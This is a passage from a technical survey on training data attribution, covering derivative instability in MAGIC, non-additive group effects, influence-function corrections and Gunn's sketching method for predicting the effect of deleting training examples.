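Near the ridge, each step multiplies small differences by about 1.5, and the prediction is good. By step 15 the parameter has reached the minimum at 1, as it would have from any nearby starting point, so the derivative is almost exactly zero. This is correct, because downweighting the example slightly would make almost no difference, but removing it entirely changes the result by 2.

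A derivative can also fail by becoming far too large. It contains a product of one matrix per training step, and *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) points out that this product grows exponentially if the matrices typically stretch the vectors they multiply. The actual effect of a removal can't keep growing like this if the model's output stays within its normal range.

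Such growth appeared in a simulated robot and in small networks trained by a learned optimizer. Averaging the outcome over random variations gave a smooth curve, but the derivatives of the separate runs varied so much that estimating their average accurately could take an impractical number of runs. This weakens the case for estimating average effects from single-run derivatives. Datamodels avoid the problem because they use only the outputs of retrained models.

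### How far real runs drift apart

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both with identical batches and random choices. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different minima, with higher loss on the straight line between them. Networks soon became less sensitive to such changes as training continued. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although more pretraining made some language models less stable. Using wider networks and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start also made training more stable.

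Removing an example also disturbs training, so removals early in training should be the hardest to predict. But a prediction can still be accurate when the run ends in a different minimum, since two minima may give nearly the same loss on a test example.

Findings differ more on how quickly runs separate. Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between copies did not grow exponentially. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) did find exponential growth when they gave 16 examples extra weight at every step. They also proved an upper limit on the distance, and this limit grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates.

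In a further test, Schioppa and colleagues slightly downweighted single examples and continued training. For BERT, influence scores predicted the resulting changes in loss well for a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. They conclude that it is wrong to judge influence functions by retraining from scratch. That conclusion is too strong for methods that differentiate through training. The scores they tested used only the checkpoint where the extra training began, so they couldn't reflect the later steps. MAGIC, which does differentiate through training, has since predicted the results of retraining from scratch.

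### Attribution while a model learns arithmetic

Lee and colleagues tested whether MAGIC works while a language model is learning a skill. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and generated arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats, called families: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, procedures in words, and code traces. Training included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test had 200 problems of the missing type, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The smaller model solved 189 of them and the larger one all 200, while models trained without arithmetic solved none.

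MAGIC gave each block of 512 tokens a score for its effect on the loss on the test answers. On the full 30,518-step run of the 86-million-parameter model, the calculation overflowed, and 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. The vector that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At that rate, a number that starts at 1 exceeds the range of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic after about 20,000 steps.

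A number format with a wider range would prevent the overflow, but the predictions would still be useless. The largest finite score was $5.5\times10^{30}$, far larger than any plausible change in loss from removing one block.

Lee and colleagues then limited the length of the vector during the backward pass. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each figure comes from 12 deletion sets, so the true correlation could be as high as about 0.7, though probably not close to 1. The scores are also no longer exact derivatives, because each time the limit shortens the vector, it shrinks the contributions of all earlier training steps relative to later ones.

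A larger constant inside Adam's square root, which can make training smoother, didn't solve the problem either. With a constant of 0.0001 or more, the model no longer learned arithmetic.

### Short windows

MAGIC worked much better on short windows of training. Lee and colleagues took checkpoints of the larger model, trained each for 100 more steps on 25,600 new blocks, and calculated derivatives for those steps only. To check the derivatives, they repeated the window 48 times for each checkpoint, each time removing a random 1% of the blocks.

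| Stage of learning | Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

A simpler method that compares gradients only at the starting checkpoint had an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21 on six windows from the two model sizes. Following the training steps therefore matters a lot, even over such a short period.

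For the smaller model with 256 blocks per step, the LDS fell from between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps to 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. It was 0.08 with 64 blocks per step and at least 0.97 with 512. But the windows with 512 blocks lasted only 25 steps, since a larger batch uses up the same data in fewer steps, so this comparison can't separate the effect of batch size from that of window length. A 100-step window with 128 blocks per step scored 0.85, higher than one of the same length with 256 blocks, which suggests that small batches aren't the only cause of low scores.

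A window branches off from the original training run, so its scores describe the blocks in that branch, not those that produced the final model. Within the windows that Lee and colleagues checked, the number of test problems solved changed by only a few. The scores therefore explain small reductions in loss, while most of the jump in ability came later.

### Scores that apply to one run

Blocks' scores in one run were nearly uncorrelated with their scores in another. Lee and colleagues compared windows that used identical blocks but differed in batch size, optimizer or the constant in Adam's square root. The rank correlations between block scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Changing the seed gave correlations of 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

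Predictions can be accurate within each run even when scores differ between runs, but those differences are a serious problem for someone choosing data for the next model. If scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.05, even an average over 20 runs would be about half noise. *Small edits, large models* (2026) calculated MAGIC scores with five seeds because a pilot study suggested that tests within a single run can miss variation between seeds.

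Patterns across whole families did carry over. As the skill appeared in the larger model, worked examples and isolated facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. They were almost equally overrepresented among the most harmful 5%. So these families contained many blocks that strongly affected the loss in either direction, and their average scores were close to zero.

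Lee and colleagues tested how much the model's performance depended on each family by removing one family at a time and training for eight passes through the remaining data, with three seeds. The model solved an average of 148 test problems after they removed random blocks, 126 without isolated facts, 139 without code traces and 144 without procedures in words. It solved none without worked examples, partly because only worked examples have the same format as the test.

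The four families rank the same by this measure as by their share of the most helpful blocks. Two orderings of four items would match by chance one time in 24, so this is suggestive at best. Nobody would have predicted from a sum of scores close to zero that removing the worked examples would stop the model from learning. However, the scores covered a much shorter period of training than the deletion test.

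### From small models to long pretraining runs

There is no fixed number of steps after which derivatives stop predicting removal. The next table compares exact derivatives in several runs, including *Bergson*'s GPT-2 fine-tuning test and the image classifiers of Ilyas and Engstrom and of Chen and colleagues.

| Run | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuning (*Bergson*) | 288 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-9, from scratch (Ilyas and Engstrom) | about 600 | 0.96 |
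| ResNet-9, from scratch (Chen and colleagues) | 2,000 | 0.91 |
| 86-million-parameter language model, window (Lee and colleagues) | 200 | 0.28 |
| 86-million-parameter language model, window (Lee and colleagues) | 400 | −0.08 |

Fine-tuning benefits from the stability of a pretrained model, and Ilyas and Engstrom designed their classifier to train smoothly. Lee and colleagues adjusted the optimizer but didn't report trying similar changes to the network's design.

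In these experiments, exact derivatives broke down over one full pretraining run of a small model, but derivatives over 100 steps could predict removals accurately. Ordinary pretraining of larger models probably has the same problem, since those runs often have more steps. Even at a tenth of the growth rate that Lee and colleagues measured, the backward vector would grow about a millionfold over 30,518 steps. But larger models are wider, which tends to make training more stable, and none of these studies tested a full pretraining run of a model with more than 86 million parameters.

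For now, short windows can't settle a question like the artist's, because the pictures may have appeared at any point in training and a window covers only the examples used within it.

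## Why do the effects of single examples not add up?

Most of the methods described so far predict the effect of removing a set of examples by adding up one number per example. This assumes additivity, meaning that the effect of removing the set is the sum of the effects of removing each example alone.

Additivity already fails in the two-step run. Training on the 2 and then the 4 takes $\theta$ to 2.5. Removing the 2 alone changes the result by −0.5, and removing the 4 alone changes it by −1.5. If these effects added up, removing both would change it by −2.0. But with both removed, $\theta$ stays at 0, a change of −2.5. The extra −0.5 is the interaction between the two examples.

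The interaction arises because the step towards 4 halves whatever training on the 2 contributed. The 2 therefore adds half a unit to the result when the 4 is present, and a full unit when it is absent. For any pair of weights, the response is

$$f(w) = 2.5 - 0.5\,w_1 - 1.5\,w_2 - 0.5\,w_1 w_2.$$

The last term is zero unless both weights differ from 0, so neither the derivatives at 0 nor exact retraining with one example removed at a time can reveal it.

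### Redundant and complementary examples

Two examples are redundant if the model needs only one of them, like the two identical pictures discussed earlier. Removing one picture changed nothing, but removing both lowered the output from 1 to 0. Examples are complementary if they help only when both are present. Suppose a model can answer a question only if its training data include both a coded message and the key to the code. Removing the message, the key, or both lowers the output by 1, but the two single effects add up to −2. Adding up single effects therefore understates the drop in output from removing redundant examples and overstates it for complementary ones.

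This can matter even when near-copies are not perfect substitutes. For example, a model that learns the mean of 1, 3, 10 and 10 learns the value 6.

| | One 10 removed | Both 10s removed |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −1 | −2 |
| Sum of exact single removals | −1.33 | −2.67 |
| Actual change | −1.33 | −4 |

Measuring each removal exactly corrects the first column but not the second. While one 10 remains, it holds the mean up.

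Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive the size of this effect for linear regression. Let $h$ be an example's leverage, which is the share of the curvature that it supplies in the direction of its own gradient. If the data contain $c$ copies of the example, then removing all of them has

$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. With two 10s among four numbers, $h$ is 1/4 and the ratio is 3. It grows without limit as $ch$ approaches 1, when the copies supply almost all the curvature in their direction and little other data remains to determine the model there.

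### Groups removed from logistic regressions

Sums of influence scores can still be useful if they rank groups correctly. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested this using regularized logistic regressions on five datasets, including spam filtering and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. In most groups, the examples shared a feature value, a cluster or a class, or all had a large influence of the same sign on one test example.

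The predicted and actual effects of removing these groups had rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The predicted sizes were often far off and usually too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the loss on a test example. Part of the high correlation may come from the wide range of group sizes, since removing 25% of the data generally changes a model more than removing 0.25%.

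Suppose a group of identical training examples supplies a share $s$ of the curvature in its direction. Removing the group changes the model's prediction by approximately the influence estimate divided by $1-s$. If $s$ is the same for every group, the estimates are all too small by the same factor, so they still rank the groups correctly. If $s$ varies, the ranking can be wrong. A group with an estimate of 1 and $s=0.9$ has an actual effect of about 10, while a group with an estimate of 3 and $s=0.1$ has an effect of about 3.3. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial datasets where the order is reversed like this, and others where the estimate has the wrong sign. They couldn't explain why the estimates worked so much better on the real datasets.

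Groups that arose naturally gave similar results. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid workers, the predicted and actual effects of removing one worker's contributions had a rank correlation between 0.77 and 0.86. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence. All of this evidence comes from models whose loss has a single minimum, so it doesn't show that the ranking would hold in a neural network.

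### Correcting how far the parameters move

One way to account for interactions is to keep the second-order terms of the Taylor expansion:

$$f(1_D) \approx f(0) + \sum_{i\in D}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} + \frac12\sum_{i,j\in D}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}.$$

In the two-step run, the mixed derivative is −0.5. It appears twice in the double sum, once for each order of the pair, so the correction is −0.5 and the prediction becomes exact.

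Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, apply this idea to influence functions computed from a finished model. If the third derivatives of the loss are small, the change in the parameters to second order in the downweights is

$$\frac1n H^{-1}g_D + \frac{1}{n^2}H^{-1}H_D H^{-1}g_D,$$

where $g_D$ and $H_D$ are the sums of the gradients and Hessians of the removed examples. The second term multiplies each member's Hessian by every member's gradient, so it has a contribution from every pair. For the two 10s, the first term is −2 and the second is −1. The total of −3 is closer to the true −4, and the higher-order terms (−0.5, −0.25 and so on) would close the gap. Basu and colleagues also raise the weights of the remaining examples so that the total weight stays constant, which makes the second-order answer exact in this example.

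In the logistic regression experiments, the correction helped most when the removal changed the model a lot. When half of a set of handwritten digits was removed, it improved the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining by over 55%. The improvement was at least 15% for single-class groups of digits of every size, but slight for small random groups. The correction hardly helped in a neural network with two hidden layers, where both the first-order and second-order estimates were far too small and had no significant correlation with the results of retraining.

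### Correcting how the measurement responds

Interactions can also arise after training, because the measurement may respond to the parameters along a curve. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for this and leave the estimate of the parameter change linear. Let $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$. The derivation has three steps:

1. Estimate the change in the parameters as $\delta = \frac1n\sum_{i\in D}u_i$, the usual influence function.
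2. Expand the measurement to second order: the change in $\varphi$ is approximately $\nabla\varphi^\top\delta + \frac12\,\delta^\top H_\varphi\,\delta$, where $H_\varphi$ is the Hessian of the measurement.
3. Substitute the first expression into the second, which gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in D}\nabla\varphi^\top u_i + \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j\in D}u_i^\top H_\varphi\,u_j.$$

The first sum is the ordinary additive prediction. In the second sum, the terms with $i=j$ come from single examples and the rest are interactions between pairs. If the measurement is a loss that curves upwards, a pair's term is positive when the two removals move the parameters in similar directions and negative when they move them in opposite directions.

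In binary logistic regression, the sign of a pair's term depends on the labels. If two similar examples have the same label, the term is positive, so adding both to the training data lowers the loss by less than their separate effects suggest. If their labels differ, the term is negative, because together the examples help locate the boundary between the classes.

The mean of 1, 3, 10 and 10 shows how the two corrections differ. Suppose the model is this mean, 6, and the measurement is its loss on a test number of 6. The slope of the loss is then zero, so the additive prediction is no change, whichever examples are removed. Removing both 10s moves the model to 2 and raises the loss by 8. Heo and colleagues' formula uses the influence function's estimated move of −2 and predicts a rise of $2^2/2 = 2$. Basu and colleagues' formula gets the move of −4 right but multiplies it by the zero slope,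 so it predicts no change. Using the correct move of −4 and accounting for the loss's curvature gives $4^2/2 = 8$, which matches the actual rise.

If the measurement is linear in the parameters, $H_\varphi$ is zero, and so is Heo and colleagues' correction. The correction would therefore account for none of the interaction in the two-step run, where the measurement is $\theta$ itself.

Heo and colleagues tested the method on six combinations of dataset and model: logistic regression and a small neural network on handwritten digits, the same type of network on FashionMNIST and on two regression datasets, and ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. For each combination, they chose 50 groups of training examples, retrained the model without each group, and measured the average loss on held-out data. Each group contained a random training example and the examples that the model treated most similarly to it, usually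 400 in all.

The pairwise correction gave the highest rank correlation in all six cases and improved on the additive sum by up to 0.67. In the harder cases, the additive sum had almost no correlation with the results. TRAK did about as well as the additive sum. Basu and colleagues' term was unstable, and adding it to the pairwise correction either made little difference or substantially lowered the correlation. The two corrections complement each other in the small example, but an expansion in the weights seems too unreliable in neural networks for the combination to work. The choice of measurement may also have favored the pairwise correction, because the average held-out loss tends to have a small slope near the end of training, so curvature accounts for more of the change.

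The same formula can guide data selection. When examples are added rather than removed, the first-order term changes sign but the pairwise term does not, so a candidate that resembles those already chosen gets a worse score. For each of seven tasks, Heo and colleagues used this score to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The average test score was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for the same method without the pairwise term. Their method was best on five tasks, but on school-level arithmetic problems it scored 52.7, while two methods that match text representations scored about 58. These results show that avoiding redundancy improves data selection, but they don't test whether the formula correctly predicts the size of a group's effect.

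### Scoring a set by the uncertainty its removal creates

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a whole set at once, by how much more uncertain the model's output for a query would be without it. A trained network gives one definite output, so they replace it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns each output a mean and a variance. In their version, two inputs count as similar if their outputs have similar gradients with respect to the network's parameters. The information loss from removing $D$ is

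$$\frac12\ln\frac{\text{variance without }D}{\text{variance with all the data}}.$$

This score accounts for redundancy. Suppose the variance is 1 before training, and each of two identical pictures provides one observation with noise of variance 1. The variance is then 1/2 after training on one picture and 1/3 after training on both. Removing one of the two pictures loses $\frac12\ln 1.5 = 0.20$ units of information, while removing both loses $\frac12\ln 3 = 0.55$, more than twice as much.

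Calculating the information loss involves the whole remaining dataset, so Tailor and colleagues also use information gain, the reduction in uncertainty from training on the set alone. They show that the two scores agree when the assumed noise is very large. But in that limit, both reduce to a sum of squared similarities between the query and each member of the set, so neither captures interactions between members.

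They build the set by repeatedly adding the example that most increases the information gain, and state that this achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain. That guarantee requires an example to become less valuable as the set grows, which isn't always true. Suppose one example reveals the sum of the query's value and an unrelated quantity, and another reveals only that quantity. The second example is useless alone, but together the two reveal the query's value.

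In one test, Tailor and colleagues removed the chosen examples, retrained, and counted how many test inputs the new model got wrong. They considered only training examples with the same label as the test input. On FashionMNIST, removing the examples chosen by the information scores caused more errors than using any competing method, at every set size. On CIFAR-10, TRAK did almost as well, and on a text task, influence functions with EK-FAC did better for smaller sets.

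In another test, 500 images planted in CIFAR-10 each had a wrong label and one of ten small patterns in a corner. Given a test image with one of the patterns, the task was to find the 50 training images that caused the model to mislabel it. Information loss ranked all 50 at the top, while the top 50 included only 5.8% of them for EK-FAC and 0.9% for TRAK. Redundancy may explain some of this gap, since each planted image has 49 others that teach the same association. But comparing the network's internal representations of the images found 98.5%, so the task doesn't require modeling how training examples interact.

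These scores have no sign and depend on the training examples' inputs but not their labels, so they do not predict $f(1_D)$. They could show that the artist's pictures had made the model more certain about an image, but not whether removing those pictures would raise or lower the image's probability.

### Why random deletions hide the problem

Gunn warns that additivity may be a good approximation for random deletions but a poor one for removing many closely related examples. Suppose removing any one of the artist's 20 pictures lowers the output by 1, and each pair removed together lowers it by a further 0.1. The single effects add up to 20, but when all 20 pictures are removed, the 190 pairs lower the output by another 19, for a total of 39.

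| | Single effects | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 pictures removed | −20 | −19 |
| Random 1% of the data removed (average) | −0.2 | −0.0019 |

A random 1% deletion includes any particular picture one time in 100, but any particular pair only about one time in 10,000. Interactions therefore make up about 1% of the average effect of a random deletion, compared with almost half of the effect of removing everything by the artist. A test on random 1% subsets would barely show the error from ignoring interactions, even though that error nearly halves the predicted effect of removing all the artist's pictures.

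The same applies to removing all the documents on one topic. If only one is removed, the others can make up for it, so each document has a small effect until most of them are gone. Larger random deletions make interactions more visible, but as with datamodels, a linear model that fits the results of those deletions well may still be inaccurate when predicting the effect of removing a whole group.

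Hu and colleagues criticize the LDS for this reason, asking whether a high score reflects better attribution or only a closer fit to the additive assumption. But the LDS compares predictions with real retraining, so being additive helps a method score well only if the outputs are themselves nearly additive on the subsets tested. The criticism does apply to using the score as evidence about coherent groups. Heo and colleagues' test, which retrains without sets of similar examples, is more informative there.

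### Finding the most influential set

If effects added up, one could also quickly find the $k$ examples whose joint removal changes an output most, by ranking all examples by their single effects and taking the top $k$. When examples interact, this can pick the wrong set. Suppose examples A and B are copies, and removing either one alone changes nothing but removing both changes the output by 10. If removing C and D changes the output by 1 each and by 2 together, the ranking picks C and D and misses A and B.

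Checking every set is impossible in practice. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) considers a study of 16,500 households, where each analysis takes one second. Trying every way to drop 16 households would take over $10^{46}$ years. The search matters because a few data points can determine a study's conclusion. In one large trial of small business loans, dropping 15 households gave a statistically significant result in the opposite direction.

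Huang and colleagues show how the top-$k$ approach fails in ordinary linear regression. They generated 1,000 points with a downward trend and 10 more points far off to one side. The line fitted to all the data has a slope of 0.52, but without the 10 distant points the slope is −0.99. When they used influence functions and exact single removals to find the 10 most influential points, both methods selected a mixture from the two groups and predicted that the slope would stay positive. The distant points hide one another's influence, an effect statisticians call masking. When any one of them is removed, the other nine still hold the line in place.

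Influence functions can miss the effect of even a single distant point. When Huang and colleagues added one point a million units away, the fitted line passed almost exactly through it. In linear regression, a point's influence score is its vertical distance from the line multiplied by a second factor, which shrinks towards zero as the point moves farther out. The distant point's score was therefore close to zero, although removing it changed the slope from nearly 1 to nearly −1. Exact retraining without each point in turn finds this one, but points in a group can still mask one another's effects.

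Removing a second example can also undo the effect of removing the first. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation, and they prove that in linear regression, removing the two examples with the largest individual effects can have a smaller effect than removing only one of them.

A better method is to remove the most influential example, refit the model, recalculate all the scores, and repeat. In Huang and colleagues' example, this found exactly the 10 distant points, since each removal left fewer points to hide the influence of the rest. Hu and colleagues found that the method also selected more influential sets than the one-pass ranking in a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network. However, it takes more computing time, because removing $k$ examples requires refitting the model about $k$ times.

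One-at-a-time removal can still fail. In the example with A, B, C and D, it would remove C first and then D, because removing either copy, A or B, has no effect while the other remains. Hu and colleagues prove that clusters of copies can also make it fail in linear regression. Huang and colleagues found no realistic dataset where the version with exact removals failed, but they tested it on an easier goal, which was to find any small set whose removal reverses a conclusion rather than the most influential set.

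Because second-order scores include a term for each pair of examples, they can be used to search over sets directly. Basu and colleagues treated this search as an optimization problem and found groups with higher scores than the top-$k$ ranking did. But they judged those groups by the same second-order estimate they had used to choose them, so the experiment doesn't show that removing the groups would change a retrained model more.

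## Can one precomputation answer any deletion query with bounded error?

A developer has to compute second-order corrections separately for each output, and these corrections leave out interactions among three or more examples. When an artist complains about a newly generated image, both the output and the set of examples to delete are new. In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn asks whether a developer could prepare for all such requests with a single precomputation.

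Gunn calls this the data deletion problem and divides it into two phases:

1. **Precomputation.** The developer has the training data and the learning algorithm $A$, but doesn't yet know the deletion set $D$ or the measurement $\varphi$. This phase may use computing resources comparable to those for training.
2. **Prediction.** Someone names $D$ and $\varphi$, and the developer estimates $f(1_D)$ much faster than by retraining. Ideally, the time needed doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

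The target is a single model, as in MAGIC, which also allows any deletion set but needs to know the measurement before it starts.

Many "unlearning" methods skip the precomputation and edit the finished model until it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. Gunn shows that no such method can have a useful guarantee that covers every learning algorithm. For example, an algorithm could train normally unless the data include one particular extra example, in which case it returns a blank model. Removing $D$ from the normal model's data, or $D$ and the extra example from the blank model's data, leaves the same training set. The method would have to give indistinguishable results in both cases, so it could do just as well starting from the blank model, which amounts to retraining. A useful guarantee therefore has to depend on how the model was trained.

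### Models that allow exact answers

For some models the problem has an exact solution. A model that learns the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 only needs to store their total, 16, and their count, 4. Removing the 10 leaves a total of 6 and a count of 3, so the new mean is $6/3 = 2$.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) extends this idea to neural networks built so that every weight matrix solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients are sums over the training data. Subtracting the removed examples' contributions from the sums and solving again gives exactly the model that retraining would produce. This requires features fixed in advance, whereas an ordinary deep network learns its features from the data.

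Exact answers also take a lot of storage. For ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large parameters, *Forgetting by Rewriting* proves that answering every possible single deletion exactly requires storing on the order of $q^2$ numbers, where $q$ is the number of features, or about a million for 1,000 features. Gunn's method works for ordinary networks but gives only approximate answers.

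### More terms of the Taylor series

The method starts from the full Taylor series of the response around $w = 0$:

$$f(w) = f(0) + \sum_i T^{(1)}_i w_i + \sum_{i,j} T^{(2)}_{ij} w_i w_j + \sum_{i,j,k} T^{(3)}_{ijk} w_i w_j w_k + \dots$$

Here $T^{(r)}$ is the table of coefficients of order $r$. The first table contains the influence function, the second covers pairs of examples, the third covers triples, and so on.

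If both examples in the two-step run get the same downweight $z$, the response is

$$f(z,z) = 2.5 - 2z - 0.5z^2.$$

At $z = 1$, the first-order prediction is 0.5, and the second-order term corrects it to the true result, 0.

With more examples, the tables soon become too large to store. $T^{(r)}$ has $n^r$ entries, so for a trillion examples the second table alone would have $10^{24}$. The developer also doesn't know the measurement yet, so would need separate tables for every parameter of the model.

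### Training on polynomials

Gunn avoids the tables by training with polynomials. Gunn first chooses a direction $\psi$, a list of one number per training example, and then gives example $i$ the downweight $z\psi_i$, where $z$ is a symbol that never receives a value. Training proceeds as usual, except that it adds and multiplies polynomials in $z$ instead of ordinary numbers and drops all powers of $z$ above some order $s$.

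In the two-step run, the first step takes $\theta$ from 0 to $1 - \psi_1 z$. The second takes it to

$$2.5 - (0.5\psi_1 + 1.5\psi_2)\,z - 0.5\,\psi_1\psi_2\,z^2.$$

The coefficient of $z$ is a weighted sum of the two first derivatives, with weights set by the direction, and the coefficient of $z^2$ contains the interaction. In general, the coefficient of $z^r$ is the sum of all the entries of $T^{(r)}$, each multiplied by the $\psi$ values of the examples it involves. One run therefore reduces each enormous table to a single number, called a projection, without writing out the table.

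Networks also use functions such as exponentials, which polynomials can approximate. For example, $e^{a+bz}$ is approximately $e^a(1 + bz + b^2z^2/2)$ to second order in $z$.

This technique is a form of forward-mode automatic differentiation, which computes derivatives alongside the training run. Unlike REPLAY, it needs only the current state. It gives all derivatives up to order $s$ along one direction, using about $s\log s$ times the computation of an ordinary run. Chen and colleagues credit Gunn for the forward pass they pair with each replay, though they use only first derivatives.

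### Recovering the effect of a deletion set

The projections mix the effects of all the training examples. To separate out the effect of $D$, Gunn uses many random directions with complex entries. Each entry $\psi_i$ has a random size and a random phase (its angle in the complex plane), and each direction has length 1.

At first order, a run's projection is $\sum_j T^{(1)}_j\psi_j$. Multiplying it by $n\bar\psi_i$, where $\bar\psi_i$ is the complex conjugate of $\psi_i$ and has the opposite phase, gives an estimate of $T^{(1)}_i$ that is correct on average. For $j \neq i$, the product $\psi_j\bar\psi_i$ has a random phase and averages to zero. For $j = i$, the phases cancel and the product averages $1/n$, which the factor of $n$ scales to 1.

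For a set of examples and any order $r$, the estimate is

$$N_r\, q_r \Big(\sum_{i\in D}\bar\psi_i\Big)^r, \qquad N_r = \binom{n+r-1}{r},$$

where $q_r$ is the coefficient of $z^r$. The factor $N_r$ counts the different products of $r$ weights. With two examples there are three at second order: $w_1^2$, $w_1w_2$ and $w_2^2$.

The next table uses the direction $(0.6, 0.8i)$ to estimate the result of removing both examples from the two-step run. The estimates are complex numbers, and the table gives their real parts. Their imaginary parts average to zero over all directions.

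| Order | Coefficient from the run | Estimated contribution | True contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | $-0.3 - 1.2i$ | −2.28 | −2.0 |
| 2 | $-0.24i$ | −0.69 | −0.5 |
| Total | | −0.47 | 0 |

A single direction gives only a rough estimate, but the average over many directions approaches the true contribution at every order. Gunn calls the result a sketch of the learning algorithm, the computer science term for a small random summary of a much larger object. The developer stores the polynomial parameters from each run. The directions take up little space because a pseudorandom function can regenerate their entries when needed.

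### Why real directions fail

The downweights are complex, even though a complex downweight doesn't correspond to any actual way of removing data, because real ones would make the estimates wrong even on average. Suppose the response contains a term in $w_1^2$, and someone wants to remove only example 2. The true contribution of this term is zero, but the estimate is proportional to the average of $\psi_1^2\bar\psi_2^2$, which is positive when $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ are real.

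With real entries, this product is never negative, so its average is positive unless one of the two entries is always zero. The estimate would then attribute some of example 1's effect to example 2. The square of a complex number can have any phase, so with complex entries the product averages to zero, as it should. Gunn sees one apparent alternative, differentiating in several directions at once, but its computing time would grow exponentially with the order.

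### Why the measurement comes first

At prediction time, the developer could use the sketches to estimate all the parameters of the retrained model and then measure the estimated model. Gunn instead applies the measurement to the polynomial parameters from each run, then combines the results.

One reason is that errors in the parameters don't average out after a nonlinear measurement. Suppose the true parameter is 2, the measurement is its square, and two estimates are 1 and 3. Their average is correct, but the average of their squares is 5 instead of 4. Averaging the parameters before measuring would work here, but only with enough sketches to make every parameter accurate. Measuring the polynomials first gives the exact coefficients of the whole response $f$ in each direction, so the developer has to estimate only one output.

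The other reason is that parameters can change a lot without affecting the output. If a model uses only the sum $a + b$, removing an example might raise $a$ by 1,000 and lower $b$ by 1,000. Estimating the two changes separately could leave large errors in the sum. In the polynomial for the sum, the changes cancel before anything is estimated. The method can therefore predict accurately even when the learning algorithm or the measurement is very unstable on its own, as long as their combination is stable.

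### Stability

Write $\lVert T^{(r)}\rVert$ for the Frobenius norm of a table, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Gunn calls the response $\alpha$-stable if

$$\lVert T^{(r)}\rVert \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

for every order $r \ge 1$ and every positive $B$. Here $B$ is a distance from the existing model in the space of weights. Removing $d$ examples changes $d$ weights by 1, which is a distance of $\sqrt d$. For $\alpha(B)$ to be small at large distances, the higher-order tables must shrink quickly.

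Stability resembles a more familiar continuity condition, under which moving the weights a distance $B$ changes the output by at most $\alpha(B)$. For complex weights, continuity implies almost the same inequality, with the Frobenius norm replaced by the operator norm, which is the largest value the order-$r$ term can take at a distance of 1. The Frobenius norm is at least as large as the operator norm and can be up to $\sqrt{N_r}$ times as large.

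Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and the response is $f(w) = c\sum_i w_i^2$. Removing one example changes the output by $c$, however many others there are. The operator norm of the second-order table is also $c$, but its Frobenius norm is $100c$ because it includes the entries for all 10,000 examples. Each sketch uses a random direction that also involves all the examples, so its estimate of the effect of removing one example is typically off by about $100c$. Although the response is continuous, its second-order effects are spread over so many examples that it would take a million sketches to bring this error down to $0.1c$.

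### The theorem and its proof

Gunn's Theorem 2 covers any deletion set of up to $d$ examples. If the response is $\alpha$-stable, the prediction differs from $f(1_D)$ by at most

$$\varepsilon\cdot\alpha(4\sqrt d)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Apart from smaller logarithmic factors, precomputation takes $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ times as much computation as training, and the storage is that of $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ models. Prediction takes the same multiple of the time needed to apply the measurement and look up the $d$ removed examples. It doesn't depend on the number of training examples or the length of the run.

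The proof bounds two errors separately. The first comes from ignoring orders above $s$:

1. The contribution of order $r$ is at most $\lVert T^{(r)}\rVert\, d^{r/2}$.
2. Applying stability at $B = 4\sqrt d$ limits this to $\alpha(4\sqrt d)/4^r$.
3. Adding up all the orders above $s$ gives less than $\alpha(4\sqrt d)/4^s$.

The second error comes from using a limited number of random directions. For one direction, the variance of the estimate at order $r$ is at most $(4d)^r\lVert T^{(r)}\rVert^2$. An ordinary average can be thrown off by a few extreme estimates, so Gunn divides the $k$ estimates into $m$ equal groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. The median can be far off only if about half of the groups are. With high probability, its error at order $r$ is at most $2^{-r}\sqrt{4m/k}\;\alpha(4\sqrt d)$. Since $\frac12 + \frac14 + \frac18 + \dots = 1$, the total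 error is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{4^s} + \sqrt{\frac{4m}{k}}\right)\alpha(4\sqrt d).$$

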